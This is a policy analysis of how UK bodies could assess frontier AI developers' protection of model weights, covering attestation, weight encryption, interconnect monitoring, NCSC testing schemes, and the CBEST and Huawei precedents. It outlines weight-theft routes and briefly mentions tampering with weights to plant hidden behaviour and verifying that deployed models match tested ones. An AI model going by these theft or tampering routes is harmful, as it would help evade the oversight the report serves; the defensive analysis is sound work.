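An assessor could then test the claim, now mostly taken on trust, that the laboratory's own administrators can't read the weights. For example, it could give an authorised attacker an administrator's account on a machine that runs the model and see whether the attacker can extract the weights from memory. The assessor could also compare the record of released keys with the attestation records to look for keys released to machines that had not passed attestation.

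The government's call also mentions side channels, a known weakness of this approach. An attacker who can't read the protected memory may still learn something from how long a calculation takes or how much power it uses. Testing for side channels takes specialist equipment and people who know the particular chip. The NCSC or a specialist laboratory could probably do it, but an ordinary auditor could not. Several frontier developers may buy the same chips, so it would make sense to test a chip design once and share the result.

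### Controls on copying weights

The call's third area is "digital rights management", a term from the entertainment industry. A film downloaded from a streaming service will play only on an approved device. A developer could similarly encrypt its weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them, and a spy who copied the file would be unable to use it.

ETSI's specification recommends that platforms support this kind of decryption, tied to named accelerators. It describes the feature as particularly useful for models that a company sends to devices at other sites. A frontier developer would have a bigger task, because it would need to manage permissions for many thousands of chips and replace the ones that fail.

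In a simple test, the assessor would copy the encrypted file to a machine that is not on the approved list and try to run the model. The assessor would also count the machines that can decrypt the file and the people who can add another. Today an assessor can count the people with access to the weights, but can't easily establish how useful a stolen copy would be.

The same area of research includes ways to confirm that a system is running exactly the weights the developer approved. These would help detect tampering, because if an intruder changed a few of the numbers to plant a hidden behaviour, the hash of the weights would no longer match that of the approved version.

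Both protections suit a finished model better than one in development. Training keeps changing the weights, so there is no fixed version to approve until training ends. Researchers also study how models work internally, and some of the 220 people with read access in the CAF example's imaginary laboratory would say they need the plain files. The government's call suggests limiting how people can access weights, which might mean that researchers send their experiments to a protected machine and get back only the results. An assessor would want to know how many researchers had exemptions.

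Controls on copying a model's weights would not stop an intruder who has taken over an approved machine from querying the model there, because querying it does not require moving the weights.

### Traffic between the chips

The largest models don't fit on one chip, so developers split them across many accelerators, which exchange data over special high-speed links. These links often bypass the parts of a computer where security software normally monitors traffic. The government wants research into detecting intruders who use the links to move between machines or steal data.

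This is difficult because weights can be moved quickly. If a model's weights fill two terabytes, a 400-gigabit-a-second link would move them in 40 seconds, while a one-gigabit-a-second connection out of the building would take about four and a half hours. A thief could therefore move the weights from a well-guarded group of machines to a poorly guarded one before anyone reacted, and then take them out slowly.

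The imaginary laboratory's logs earned the top grade under the CAF, but they might not show weights moving from one accelerator's memory to another machine in the same building. If the laboratory had suitable monitoring, an assessor could have an authorised tester send a dummy file over the internal links and time how long the laboratory took to notice.

This may not work at full scale. Accelerators exchange huge amounts of data in normal use, including pieces of the model, and monitoring that slowed them down would cost the developer money every day. The government asked respondents about these costs, and about which protections a company could add to existing machines and which it would have to build in from the start.

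### The other four areas

The rest of the programme covers subjects that an assessor could already examine to some extent.

| Research area | In plain words | What an assessor could check more easily |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-domain solutions | Guarded gateways between networks of different trust levels | Whether anything except permitted data can pass from the weights' network to the office network |
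| Advanced cryptography | Ways to compute with data while keeping it hidden | Which machines and suppliers never see readable weights |
| Observability and telemetry | Records from every part of an AI system | Whether staff can reconstruct a staged break-in from the records |
| Adversarial machine learning defence | Measures against working out a model or its data from its answers | How closely a tester can imitate the model with a fixed number of questions |

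Cross-domain gateways are probably the closest to practical use. The government counts them among Britain's strengths, and the NCSC already has security principles for them, which would give its staff a starting point for a test. The gateways still need to be made cheap and fast enough for AI. Cryptography looks furthest from practical use, and the call includes it only "where applicable".

### The promise on AI verification

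On 12 October 2026 the government announced several measures against AI risks, including support for "AI verification". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes this as an emerging field that helps check developers' claims about how they have built, tested and assessed their systems. The government promised more details "in the coming months", but the short passage on verification gives no funding figure, method or timetable.

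AISI might test a model before release and find that its safeguards work. The developer might then release a slightly different version, perhaps for innocent reasons. An evaluator who only sends questions to the model would have trouble telling the two apart. If the evaluator had recorded a hash of the tested weights, the developer could use attestation to show that its public servers were running those weights. The evaluator would not need a copy of the weights to make the comparison.

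Signed records could support other claims, such as when a training run took place and on which machines. They would show much less about what a developer had not done. A company could provide perfect records for its main data centre while training another model on machines that produce no records, and the checker would need some other way to find those machines.

The government's announcement does not specify whether verification would extend to developer security. Its description covers how companies develop, test and assess AI systems, and a claim that nobody could steal the weights does not quite fit any of these. Money for verification could still help a security assessor, because the tools for the two tasks overlap. The announcement does not assign the checking to the NCSC or AISI. It refers to Britain's expertise and to leading UK-based organisations in the field, which suggests that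 at least some of the support would go to outside bodies.

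## The private testers that the NCSC approves

The NCSC mostly leaves the testing of other organisations to private firms. It writes a standard, approves the firms that meet it and checks some of their work. An organisation that wants a test chooses and pays one of these firms. A frontier developer that asked the NCSC for a security assessment would therefore probably get a list of approved firms. Four of these schemes could apply to a frontier developer.

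| Scheme | What the client provides | What the firm does | What comes out, and for whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHECK | Network plans, security procedures, test accounts | Looks for weaknesses in an agreed system and exploits them | A rated list of weaknesses with fixes, for the client and the NCSC |
| Cyber Resilience Audit | Evidence about its security | Compares the evidence with the CAF | An audit report, for the client and probably for its sector's oversight body, if it has one |
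| Cyber Adversary Simulation | Objectives, and limits on disruption | Studies the organisation, then attacks it as a state or criminal group might | An account of how well the client stopped, noticed and handled the attack, for the client |
| Cyber Resilience Test Facilities | A product, and evidence of how its maker built it | Checks the maker's security claims | A report for the maker, which can show it to customers |

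### Penetration tests under CHECK

In a penetration test, a tester tries to break into a system with an attacker's tools. Under the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), the firm and the client first meet to agree which system to test, which attackers to worry about and how much time the work needs. The firm describes its tools there and must discuss any others before using them.

The testers then try to get in from outside, to gain extra privileges from inside and to move on to other networks. They must look for "all obvious potential vulnerabilities" within the agreed scope, and they stay in contact with the client so both sides know which tests are under way. In their report, they rate each weakness as high, medium, low or informational and propose a fix.

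Some of these rules would limit a test of an AI laboratory. A client can exclude critical parts of a system that a test might disrupt, and the firm must then assess those parts another way, such as by comparing their software versions with lists of known flaws. A developer might well exclude its training cluster, where a crash would be expensive. Testers also may not remove sensitive data from the client's network, apart from what goes into the report, so they would have to show that they could steal the weights without actually doing so, perhaps by copying out a dummy file. The report must record every restriction the client imposed, and an official who obtained a report should probably read that part first.

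Team leaders need a "Principal" title from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body, and team members need the lower "Practitioner" title. All need at least SC clearance, the government vetting for regular access to SECRET material. The firm must hold a Cyber Essentials Plus certificate, which covers basic security on its own systems.

These checks don't establish that a firm understands AI hardware. The *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer’s Guide* (NCSC, 2024) warns that the NCSC has not assessed any CHECK firm's ability to research specialist technologies. The warning is mainly about industrial equipment, but AI accelerators and the links between them raise the same problem. A developer would have to check for itself whether a firm understood this hardware.

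CHECK firms must send the NCSC their reports on systems below SECRET. If a developer commissioned a CHECK test, the NCSC would presumably receive a detailed list of the developer's weaknesses without any new power. However, the NCSC promises to use the reports only to judge the testing firms and to study trends across government, the public sector and critical infrastructure. It keeps the raw data in-house and anonymises the results. Under those terms, it could not brief ministers or AISI on a named developer. The NCSC acknowledges that some customers are still uncomfortable with it receiving the reports.

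### Audits and simulated attacks

In a Cyber Resilience Audit, an approved firm independently reviews an organisation against the CAF, as one did for the imaginary laboratory. The NCSC's *Cyber Resilience Audit Scheme Standard* (2024) lets each firm define its own audit method. The firm's head consultant must hold a chartered title in security audit, and the leader of each audit must hold at least a Principal title. The firm sends the NCSC an annual report on its business, but its listed duties don't include CHECK's rule about handing over clients' reports.

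An oversight body can adopt the NCSC's Cyber Resilience Audit scheme for its sector and add its own requirements. The first to do so were the Department of Health and Social Care, NHS England and Northern Ireland's Department of Finance, according to UKAuthority's *NCSC launches Cyber Resilience Audit scheme*. Frontier AI has no oversight body, so a developer could leave theft out of an audit's scope and still truthfully announce that an NCSC-approved firm had audited it.

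Cyber Adversary Simulation (CyAS), which the NCSC launched on 11 November 2026, comes closest to a real attack. The testing firm researches the client's technology and likely enemies, then plans an attack based on them (Chapman, 2026, *NCSC launches new CyAS scheme to bolster UK cyber resilience*). Its testers may write their own exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) or combine hacking with physical entry (Shepherd, 2026, *NCSC puts critical infrastructure to the test with new assessment scheme*). The client can name business impacts that the testers must avoid, and the testers clean up afterwards.

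The NCSC says these testers work towards agreed objectives and are not "constrained by documented tactics, techniques and procedures" (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *NCSC Launches Cyber Adversary Testing to Help Build Resilience*). At an AI laboratory, the objective could simply be to copy the model weights.

With this freedom, a simulation team might find the forgotten research cluster through its own reconnaissance and take the weights from there, whereas a CHECK team would normally keep to the agreed network addresses. The simulation team could also attack at midnight to see whether anyone notices before staff read the logs in the morning.

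The client may specify the reporting requirements and any measurements it wants, according to The Cyber Scheme's *Red Team Manager* (2026), a guide to running red-team exercises. For a laboratory, the most useful measurement would probably be the time between the testers' first access to the weights and the first response.

CyAS is still a trial version, which the NCSC calls a "Minimum Viable Product" and will use to gauge demand and refine the method. The scheme is partly a response to the uneven quality of services on the market, which "can vary significantly" according to the NCSC's blog post *Cyber Adversary Simulation (CyAS)*. ThreatCluster's *Launch of Cyber Adversary Simulation Scheme Standards* (2026), an automated summary of the scheme's documents, lists separate standards for a testing company, its technical work and its reports, plus a competency framework for staff. The scheme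 is too new for anyone to know how well these standards separate good firms from bad ones.

### Tests of products

The Cyber Resilience Test Facilities are private laboratories that assess a product and how its maker develops it. They use a method called principles-based assurance, in which the assessor breaks a principle into claims that are easier to check, then looks for evidence of each claim in documents, interviews and test results. For example, one principle in the NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) is that the maker should protect the systems on which it assembles software for release. The claims under it include that the maker uses multifactor login and regularly reviews who still needs access. If the evidence for a claim falls short, the assessor works out what risk this leaves.

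A developer could submit the application its customers use. The assessment would cover some of the systems used to build the application and its defences against attack from the internet, but not the developer's whole network. According to the NCSC's *Principles Based Assurance (PBA)*, the assessment also assumes a "commodity threat", which roughly means attackers with widely available tools. Makers that expect stronger attackers and want their hardware assessed have to consult the NCSC or a test facility separately.

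The facilities may be more useful for equipment that a laboratory buys. NCC Group's *Strengthening cross domain product assurance to support Acubed IT’s entry* describes an assessment of a platform that moves work between systems at different classification levels. A laboratory that wanted a guarded gateway between the systems that store its model weights and its office network could ask the seller for such a report. The laboratory would still need to test its own installation, because a secure gateway does little good if an engineer has left another route open.

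There are only four of these facilities, according to Infinum's *We Became One of Only Four NCSC-Certified Cyber Resilience Test Facilities*. For the other schemes, the NCSC directs buyers to lists of approved firms, but its CHECK and audit standards and the launch coverage of CyAS don't include totals. The audit list is still growing, and Wavenet (2026), a technology services company, announced in July that it had joined.

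### What a developer could commission today

UKAuthority reports that the Cyber Resilience Audit is open to all organisations, which makes it the simplest to obtain. Any company that makes a connected product can approach a test facility.

It is less clear whether any developer can buy a CHECK test. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* describes a scheme for central government, public bodies and critical national infrastructure, and refers everyone else to general guidance on buying a penetration test. But *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025* (Cradduck, 2025), written for the testing firm Pen Test Partners, says CHECK is open to any organisation that wants that level of assurance. Both may be right, since the NCSC page explains who the scheme is for but doesn't expressly exclude other buyers. A developer that sells to government might also need a test as a supplier, according to Pen Test Partners'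 *CHECK penetration testing*. That test would probably cover the service that departments use, and might not cover the systems that store the model weights.

CyAS is meant particularly for critical infrastructure, government and other essential sectors. A large developer with mature monitoring would fit the NCSC's technical description of a suitable client, and nothing in the launch coverage rules it out, but it might have to ask whether it is eligible. If it isn't, it could still hire the same testers for a similar exercise outside the scheme.

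So a willing developer could probably arrange most of a serious assessment now. But the developer would choose the firm, agree the scope, pay the bill and decide who else outside government read the result. CHECK firms also have to collect evidence that their customers are satisfied, and a customer may be happier with a mild report. The NCSC does guard against the worst cases. If a client insists on a test that the firm knows will not help, the firm must record its advice and the client's decision in the report.

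### Hired testers and hostile states

If an excellent CyAS firm spent six weeks trying to reach a developer's model weights and failed, the developer would be going too far if it announced that it could withstand a hostile state. Success would have been strong evidence of a problem, since a state could presumably do whatever a handful of contractors did, but failure is much weaker evidence of security, because a state has several things that the contractors lacked.

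The most obvious difference between these testers and a state attacker is time. Suppose a laboratory makes serious mistakes, such as leaving a server open to the internet, at random but four times a year on average, and corrects each one after a week. Testers who work for six weeks have about a 42% chance of being there before at least one such mistake is corrected. A state that watches for two years can expect to see about eight.

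Testers can make up for much of this by starting from an assumed breach. The client gives them an employee's laptop and password, so they start with the access a patient attacker might have gained after months of effort. CHECK already allows this, since its internal tests can start from an "assumed or gained" identity. The exercise then can't measure how hard it is to get the first account, but that seems an acceptable limitation, given that a start-up took over two OpenAI employee accounts in July.

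A state may also know of software flaws that nobody else has found. A CyAS team can look for new flaws, but it may not find one in a well-defended product within the time the client has paid for. The client can instead simulate such a flaw by giving the testers full control of one machine. If the team started from the login server, a storage server and an accelerator in turn, it would learn which single failure would expose the weights. This is a good way to check RAND's requirement for independent layers of security, though it can't show how many real flaws a state knows. AI models that can find flaws, a skill that AISI tests, may help hired teams catch up somewhat with states, but states can use such models too.

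Even perfect software would not stop every attack. ARIA, a UK government research agency, wants to fund software that developers can mathematically prove is secure. Its *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* excludes attacks that trick staff, compromise suppliers or exploit physical signals from a machine, but calls them "real and consequential".

Insider threats are harder to test for than technical flaws. The laboratory could ask one of its 12 storage administrators to act as a spy, tell almost nobody else, and see whether the second team that reviews administrators' activity noticed. This would test the technical limits on what a disloyal employee could do. It would not show whether an administrator would accept a bribe or give in to a threat against relatives abroad, and no reputable firm would try either on a real person. It also would not show whether a state already had someone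 on the staff.

The same problem arises with suppliers. A state can break into the company that makes a laboratory's network equipment and hide malicious code in an update. Hired testers have permission to attack only their client, so they can't find out whether the supplier would stop such an attack. But they can put a harmlessly altered update into the laboratory's own systems and see whether anyone catches it.

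The laboratory would need other evidence to judge the supplier itself. NCSC's *Vendor Security Assessment*, guidance for network operators, recommends combining the vendor's own evidence with tests and third-party information. It adds that this approach "will always be fallible", because the evidence only gives examples of how a vendor behaves and the work has to continue for years.

Hired testers can gain some of the physical access that a state could. They can follow an employee through a door or leave a small device on the office network, but a state could also rent the flat next door for a year or search an engineer's laptop at a border. No private firm can gather signals intelligence, which states get by intercepting communications. However, the client can give testers the network plans, the staff list and a few weeks of internal messages, which contain much of what an eavesdropper would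 learn.

With generous starting assumptions of this kind, a good team could probably judge soundly whether a developer meets RAND's SL3. It might also imitate the routine state operations of SL4 reasonably closely, but no commercial exercise will resemble the attack that the SL5 draft assumes.

### What GCHQ's own staff could add

GCHQ could improve such a test without attacking anything itself. Its analysts may know which suppliers a hostile state has already compromised, which kinds of employee it approaches and what it tends to do once inside a network. An NCSC official who reviewed the test plan could tell the team to start from a particular supplier's maintenance account. The team would then test a route that a real attacker was using, instead of having to guess one.

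GCHQ presumably also employs people who can get into well-defended foreign networks. Their skills would be closer to those of the attackers who matter most at SL4 and SL5. However, none of the four schemes offers companies a test by GCHQ's own staff, and there are good reasons why GCHQ would find it hard to offer one.

One problem is that people with the necessary skills are scarce. Even for routine clearance checks on CHECK testers, the NCSC asks customers to allow as much time as possible because of "resource constraints" in its own team and in the national vetting service. That is only loose evidence about its most skilled technical staff, but testing an AI laboratory would require people who understand both state attacks and AI hardware, and frontier developers are trying to hire the same people. A single visit would also not be enough, partly because frontier developers' systems change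 all the time. Andrew Costis of the security company AttackIQ told Muncaster that teams need to repeat an attack after fixing a weakness and adapt their tests as systems change.

Secrecy is probably the greater obstacle. An attack leaves traces in the developer's logs, which a good security team would study. If GCHQ used a flaw that only it knew about, the developer might discover the flaw and report it to the software's maker, which would then fix it for everyone, including the people GCHQ spies on. GCHQ would therefore have a reason to hold back its best methods, so even a test by its own staff could understate what a hostile state can do.

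The developer might not want NCSC staff in the building anyway. Some CHECK customers are uneasy about sending the NCSC a single report, and a live test would show GCHQ far more about how to get into the company. An American developer would have to consider what its foreign customers and its own government would think of that. It might also wonder whether GCHQ would use the knowledge for spying, and it could not check a promise that GCHQ wouldn't.

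As a compromise, cleared private testers could do the hands-on work while the NCSC supplied the scenario. The developer could then let in a firm under an ordinary contract, and GCHQ would not have to reveal its tools. But SC clearance covers regular access only up to SECRET, and much of the relevant intelligence is probably more tightly restricted. The testers might be told to start from one supplier's account without being told why, and the developer would have to pay for an exercise, and perhaps for expensive repairs, for reasons that nobody could share with it.

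## Two British precedents: testing banks and examining Huawei

British banks already go through something close to this compromise. Since 2014, under a Bank of England scheme called CBEST, private testers have attacked banks' live systems using the methods of real criminals and spies. Regulators follow the work from the first letter to the last repair. The government made a very different arrangement with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. From 2010, Huawei paid for a centre in Oxfordshire where security-cleared experts searched its products for flaws and reported them to the British authorities.

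### The four phases of a CBEST test

A CBEST test takes 9 to 12 months on average, according to the Bank of England's guide for participating firms, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. Three regulators share the scheme: the Bank, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

The first phase, initiation, lasts about six weeks. The regulator writes to the bank, which has 40 working days to get in touch. The bank then forms a control group, a few senior people who manage the test and are the only staff who know about it. The regulator picks the important services to test, and the control group proposes the computer systems that support them. Together they agree what the testers should try to do to each system, such as stealing or altering its data or stopping it from working. The bank then hires a threat intelligence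 firm and a testing firm from an approved list. The Bank of England accredits these firms, which must also belong to CREST, an industry body with an enforceable code of conduct.

Over about the next ten weeks, the intelligence firm studies the bank as an attacker would. It avoids touching the bank's systems where it can, so that the security team does not notice. The Bank of England wants the bank to describe its systems and suppliers to the firm, to make up for the firm's limited time and legal constraints. The firm then profiles the most likely attackers and writes scenarios for the testers. It must always consider disloyal employees and compromised suppliers. The regulators review the scenarios at a three-hour workshop, and the firm must address their comments before finalising its reports.

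The attack phase lasts about 14 weeks. The testers work on live systems unless law or ethics prevents it. They wait until afterwards to assess how well the bank detected and handled the attack, because questioning its security team earlier would reveal the test.

The closing phase lasts about four weeks. In it, the bank completes a plan for repairs and the testers tell the regulator how the exercise went. The regulator then supervises the repairs, which can take much longer.

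Several rules protect the bank's customers. The control group can halt the test at any time if it fears damage to a system. The testing firm needs permission for every system it attacks, or it could break the Computer Misuse Act, the main British law against hacking. In a destructive scenario, the testers may go only as far as the point where they could cause damage. If the intelligence firm finds a serious hole, it tells the control group at once. The bank can then close the hole, and the testers can carry on as if it were still open.

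Other rules make it harder for a bank to arrange a flattering result. The testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that the bank has left weak systems out of scope, warned its security team about the test or pressed the testers for a favourable report. The bank's contracts with both firms commit it to giving the regulator every draft and final report on request. The bank first removes details such as system names and network addresses, so the regulator learns how weak its security is without holding information that attackers could use.

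### What the testers found in 2025

The latest annual summary, the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), covers 13 tests. Testers simulating state attackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders used 469 tactics successfully, or about 36 per test. A tactic is one step in an attack, such as stealing a password, so 469 is not the number of times the testers reached their final targets.

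Many of the weaknesses were basic. Some firms had unpatched systems, and some gave administrators more access than they needed. Employees kept passwords in spreadsheets and on open file shares. Helpdesks dealt with callers without properly checking who they were. Some firms had not separated their software development systems from those that serve customers, and some had monitoring too poor to detect data leaving.

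These firms are closely supervised, and their sector has had such tests for more than a decade. Frontier developers are younger and have no equivalent supervision, so they very likely have some of the same faults. The supervised firms also rated their own threat intelligence work, and their scores beat the targets in every area despite these weaknesses.

The NCSC has a small part in this testing. It supplied advice for the annual summary, with examples of how known attackers behave. During scoping, the regulator also checks whether the bank has signed up for the NCSC's free warning service, but neither task involves NCSC staff attacking a bank.

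### Why banks say yes

The Bank of England's guide describes the regulator's letter as a request. A bank can also volunteer for a test, and the regulators may ask for one after an incident. But the request comes from the authorities that decide whether the bank may operate. A British bank needs authorisation from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) to take deposits, and regulators can order a review by an outside expert under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The PRA's annual report for 2025/26 has a section on these reviews. A bank that declined the request would presumably expect a firmer demand.

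So banks seem to take part largely because the regulators have legal power over them, even though the regulators rarely need to mention it. That power matters most after the test, when the bank has to pay for repairs that its managers might prefer to postpone.

### The centre in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in November 2010 because British telecoms companies were installing Huawei equipment in critical networks. The building met the government's standards for a secure facility, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*. Huawei owned the centre and, according to Capacity Media, funded it. Oliver Dowden, then the minister responsible, told Verdict that GCHQ vetted the centre's employees, but the centre was legally part of Huawei to protect the company's intellectual property.

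Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee doubted that such a centre could be independent. In June 2013 it recommended that GCHQ employ the centre's staff or, at the very least, that the government strengthen its oversight of the centre, according to the UK government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the National Security Adviser. The government chose stronger oversight and set up a board in 2014. The head of the NCSC later chaired it, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy and other seats for officials and telecoms companies. The board decided by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say in a dispute.

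The staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services hold. Vetting typically took six months, during which new recruits worked under escort. The board's *Annual Report 2018* records that three recruits failed vetting and had to leave. Auditors from Ernst & Young, whom the government paid, checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering. They found no major concerns, although in 2020 Huawei was late delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware that the centre requested.

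The NCSC approved the centre's programme and wanted it to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year. It normally told the NCSC, the affected telecoms companies and Huawei about each flaw at the same time. In rare cases of national significance, it could delay giving Huawei the full details so that British network operators could protect themselves first. This happened in 2019, according to the board's *Annual Report 2020*.

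### Matching the code to the product

Programmers write software as source code, which a program called a compiler turns into the binary file that a machine runs. Source code is much easier to examine than a binary. Huawei gave the centre its source code, but British telecoms companies installed binaries that Huawei had produced in China. The experts therefore wanted to compile the source code themselves and compare the result with the binary in use. A match would show that they had examined the software running in British networks, but not that the code was any good.

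They could not get a match, partly because Huawei's headquarters had sent only part of the source code. It sent everything again by December 2017, and every new package contained more code than before. A harder problem was that Huawei itself could not reliably turn the same source code into the same binary. According to the board's *Annual Report 2019*, this was because the machines that compiled the code contained leftovers from earlier jobs, some compilers were out of date and could give different results from identical input, and Huawei's teams tracked versions in different ways.

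After much work, the centre matched one product in a trial of four, but no British company could install that version because it depended on other software that their networks lacked. The centre had matched eight builds by the end of 2019. The Oversight Board noted that each match came from a special project rather than Huawei's normal way of working, and the NCSC doubted that this would last.

The most revealing check came in June 2018, when NCSC staff visited Huawei in Shanghai. The company presented its process for managing software components. The visitors then chose a component, the encryption library OpenSSL, and had engineers search Huawei's live development database for it. They found an unmanageable number of permitted versions, some with known flaws. The centre's own analysis of the software in a 4G base station found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL in four versions. A later release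 had only six complete copies but still seemed vulnerable to ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

### "Limited assurance"

In *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the board still concluded that the centre was providing assurance that the risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". A year later, the board could give "only limited assurance" of this because of the mismatched code and the shortcomings in Huawei's engineering. It repeated that verdict in 2019, when it found no material progress, and again in 2020, despite finding a little progress.

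The NCSC believed the defects came from poor engineering, not from the Chinese state, and that many kinds of attacker could exploit them. It also thought the centre was doing its job well, since the arrangement existed to find such problems.

It was hard to get Huawei to fix these problems. GCHQ's security arm had first demanded proper version control in 2010. The centre described many of the remaining faults in a 2016 report, which Huawei rejected. Those faults were still there in 2018. Huawei then promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the Oversight Board called this no more than an initial budget for unspecified activities.

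Huawei did better at repairing individual faults. After the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment in 2019, Huawei's first fix introduced another major fault. The NCSC made Huawei rewrite the code, and the centre examined it again. The board's *Annual Report 2021* credits Huawei with sustained progress on faults of this kind during 2020, but finds "no overall improvement" in the quality of its software engineering and security.

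### The Act and the orders

American sanctions, rather than the centre's findings, led directly to the ban on Huawei. In 2019 the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist, and in May 2020 it tightened the rules on products made with American technology. The NCSC feared that neither it nor the centre could provide enough assurance about some of the products Huawei would make under the new rules. In July 2020 the government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027.

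Ministers needed a law to enforce this. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 placed new security duties on telecoms companies and let ministers restrict the use of equipment from a named supplier. The government announced a consultation on draft orders in February 2022 (*Government consults on legal direction to restrict Huawei in UK telecoms networks*). It sent the final orders to 35 network operators that October (*Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022).

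The orders contain 12 requirements, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring direction under s.105Z12 of the Communications Act 2003*. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has to gather information on whether the operators comply. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, lists several interim deadlines, including one to remove Huawei equipment from the core of the networks by the end of 2023. The restrictions bind the operators that buy the equipment, so the government did not have to make a Chinese company do anything.

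The oversight board no longer exists. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government replaced it with "stronger departmental governance arrangements" and that some Huawei equipment is still in use.

### How the two arrangements compare

| | CBEST | Huawei centre |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The bank's live systems, for about 14 weeks | Source code and equipment throughout the year, with some visits to Huawei in China |
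| Independence | Outside firms do the testing; the regulator agrees the scope and can read drafts | Huawei employs the experts; the government vets them and the NCSC approves their programme |
| Who pays | The bank | Huawei, except for the yearly audit of the centre's independence |
| Publication | A yearly summary that names no bank | A detailed yearly report on Huawei |
| After the testers find faults | The bank plans repairs and its regulator supervises them | The NCSC and telecoms companies press Huawei for repairs |

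In both cases, the company being examined paid for the work. The Huawei centre still reported findings that embarrassed Huawei year after year, probably because the NCSC controlled the programme and the clearances, and because the findings went to the NCSC and Huawei's customers without Huawei's approval. A frontier developer could therefore pay for its own assessment without making it worthless.

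In 2020, however, a contractual matter weakened the NCSC's control over the programme by limiting its choice of which products to examine. The Oversight Board insisted that nothing should constrain that choice, legally or practically.

### Applying CBEST to a frontier developer

CBEST is the closer model, because the testers attack the company itself, while the Huawei centre mostly examined what the company sold.

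A developer could agree to a CBEST-style test now, under contracts much like the banks', with the NCSC and AISI taking the regulators' place. The two bodies would agree with the developer what the testers should try to do, such as copy the weights of its best unreleased model. They would then comment on the scenarios, read the draft reports and track the fixes. Their role would remove the main weakness of the NCSC's private testing schemes, which is that the client controls the scope and the report.

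Regulators insist on live tests of banks even though their payment systems are costly to interrupt, and a control group can stop the tests. The same arrangement could address the concern of developers who would object that an attack could interrupt an expensive training run. Keeping a test secret might be harder than at a bank, because many AI agents work inside a frontier developer and the control group would have to keep its plans out of any files those agents can search.

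The developer might also replace its best model before a year-long test ended. The accounts, storage and networks that protect the weights probably change more slowly, so the testers should target those systems and take whichever model they find there.

CBEST also has a procedure for firms that work in several countries. The bank can ask foreign regulators to join the test, and they all agree on the method before it starts. An American developer might be more comfortable with a test that its own government had joined, but that government would have to be willing to take part.

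Publication would need a different approach. Readers of a summary of tests at 13 financial firms can't tell which one kept its passwords in a spreadsheet, but if AISI published a summary of tests at three developers, people in the industry would soon work out who had failed. The Huawei reports named the company and described its faults in detail, but usually after the centre had told the company and its customers about them. For an AI developer, it would be safer to give ministers a confidential report first and publish a version once the developer has made the repairs.

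### A Banbury for model weights

A permanent team like Huawei's would have a large advantage over visiting testers, because it would get to know the developer's systems over several years and could keep asking about a fault until someone fixed it. It could also use the method that worked in Shanghai, choosing its own examples from live records instead of accepting a presentation.

Examining AI developers in the same way would require many specialists. The Huawei centre employed about 39 people to examine one company's products for one country, while AISI has over 100 technical staff for all its work. Several developers would each need a team, and security-cleared specialists were already scarce in 2018.

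The team would also have to work on the developer's own premises. Huawei was willing to keep its source code in Banbury, but a copy of a developer's weights there would give thieves another place to steal them from. For OpenAI and Anthropic, this would mostly mean working in the United States. American law could then disrupt the inspections. US sanctions on Huawei applied to the Banbury centre because it was part of Huawei's British company, and it had trouble obtaining some of its testing tools. Huawei and the NCSC both wanted the inspections to continue, and in November 2020 they agreed to move the centre into a separate company as the only way to keep it going.

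### Licences and customers

The bigger difference is what a company loses if it refuses to be tested. A bank would risk its licence. Huawei depended on British telecoms companies, which could buy from other suppliers and eventually had to. A frontier developer does not need a British licence to train a model, which is partly why some parliamentarians want new powers over AI developers. But the developer's British customers, including government departments, could make a security test a condition of buying.

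The threat to stop buying would work less well than it did with Huawei. Removing a Huawei base station also removes its flaws from the British network. If Britain stopped buying a developer's model, someone could still steal the weights in California and use them against Britain. The government would lose the use of the model while still facing most of the risk, and the developer would know this when deciding how seriously to take the threat.

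## The AI Security Institute: its new name, its work and its access by consent

Frontier developers already let the AI Security Institute (AISI) examine unreleased models. They do this voluntarily, and no licence depends on it. If developers ever agreed to a British check of their own security, it would probably grow out of this arrangement. Ministers had other risks in mind when they named the institute, although the name suggests that it already does such checks.

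### The renaming in Munich

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government said in that day's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

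The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-generated images of child abuse. The institute would also assess the risks of frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. The press release said it would work with the wider national security community too, and build on the NCSC's expertise.

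Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. This was mostly fair, because the institute had been testing models in areas that matter to national security since November 2023. The clearest changes were that it gained a crime team and explicitly excluded bias from its work.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave more detail in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any source, "open or closed". He also wrote that future dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

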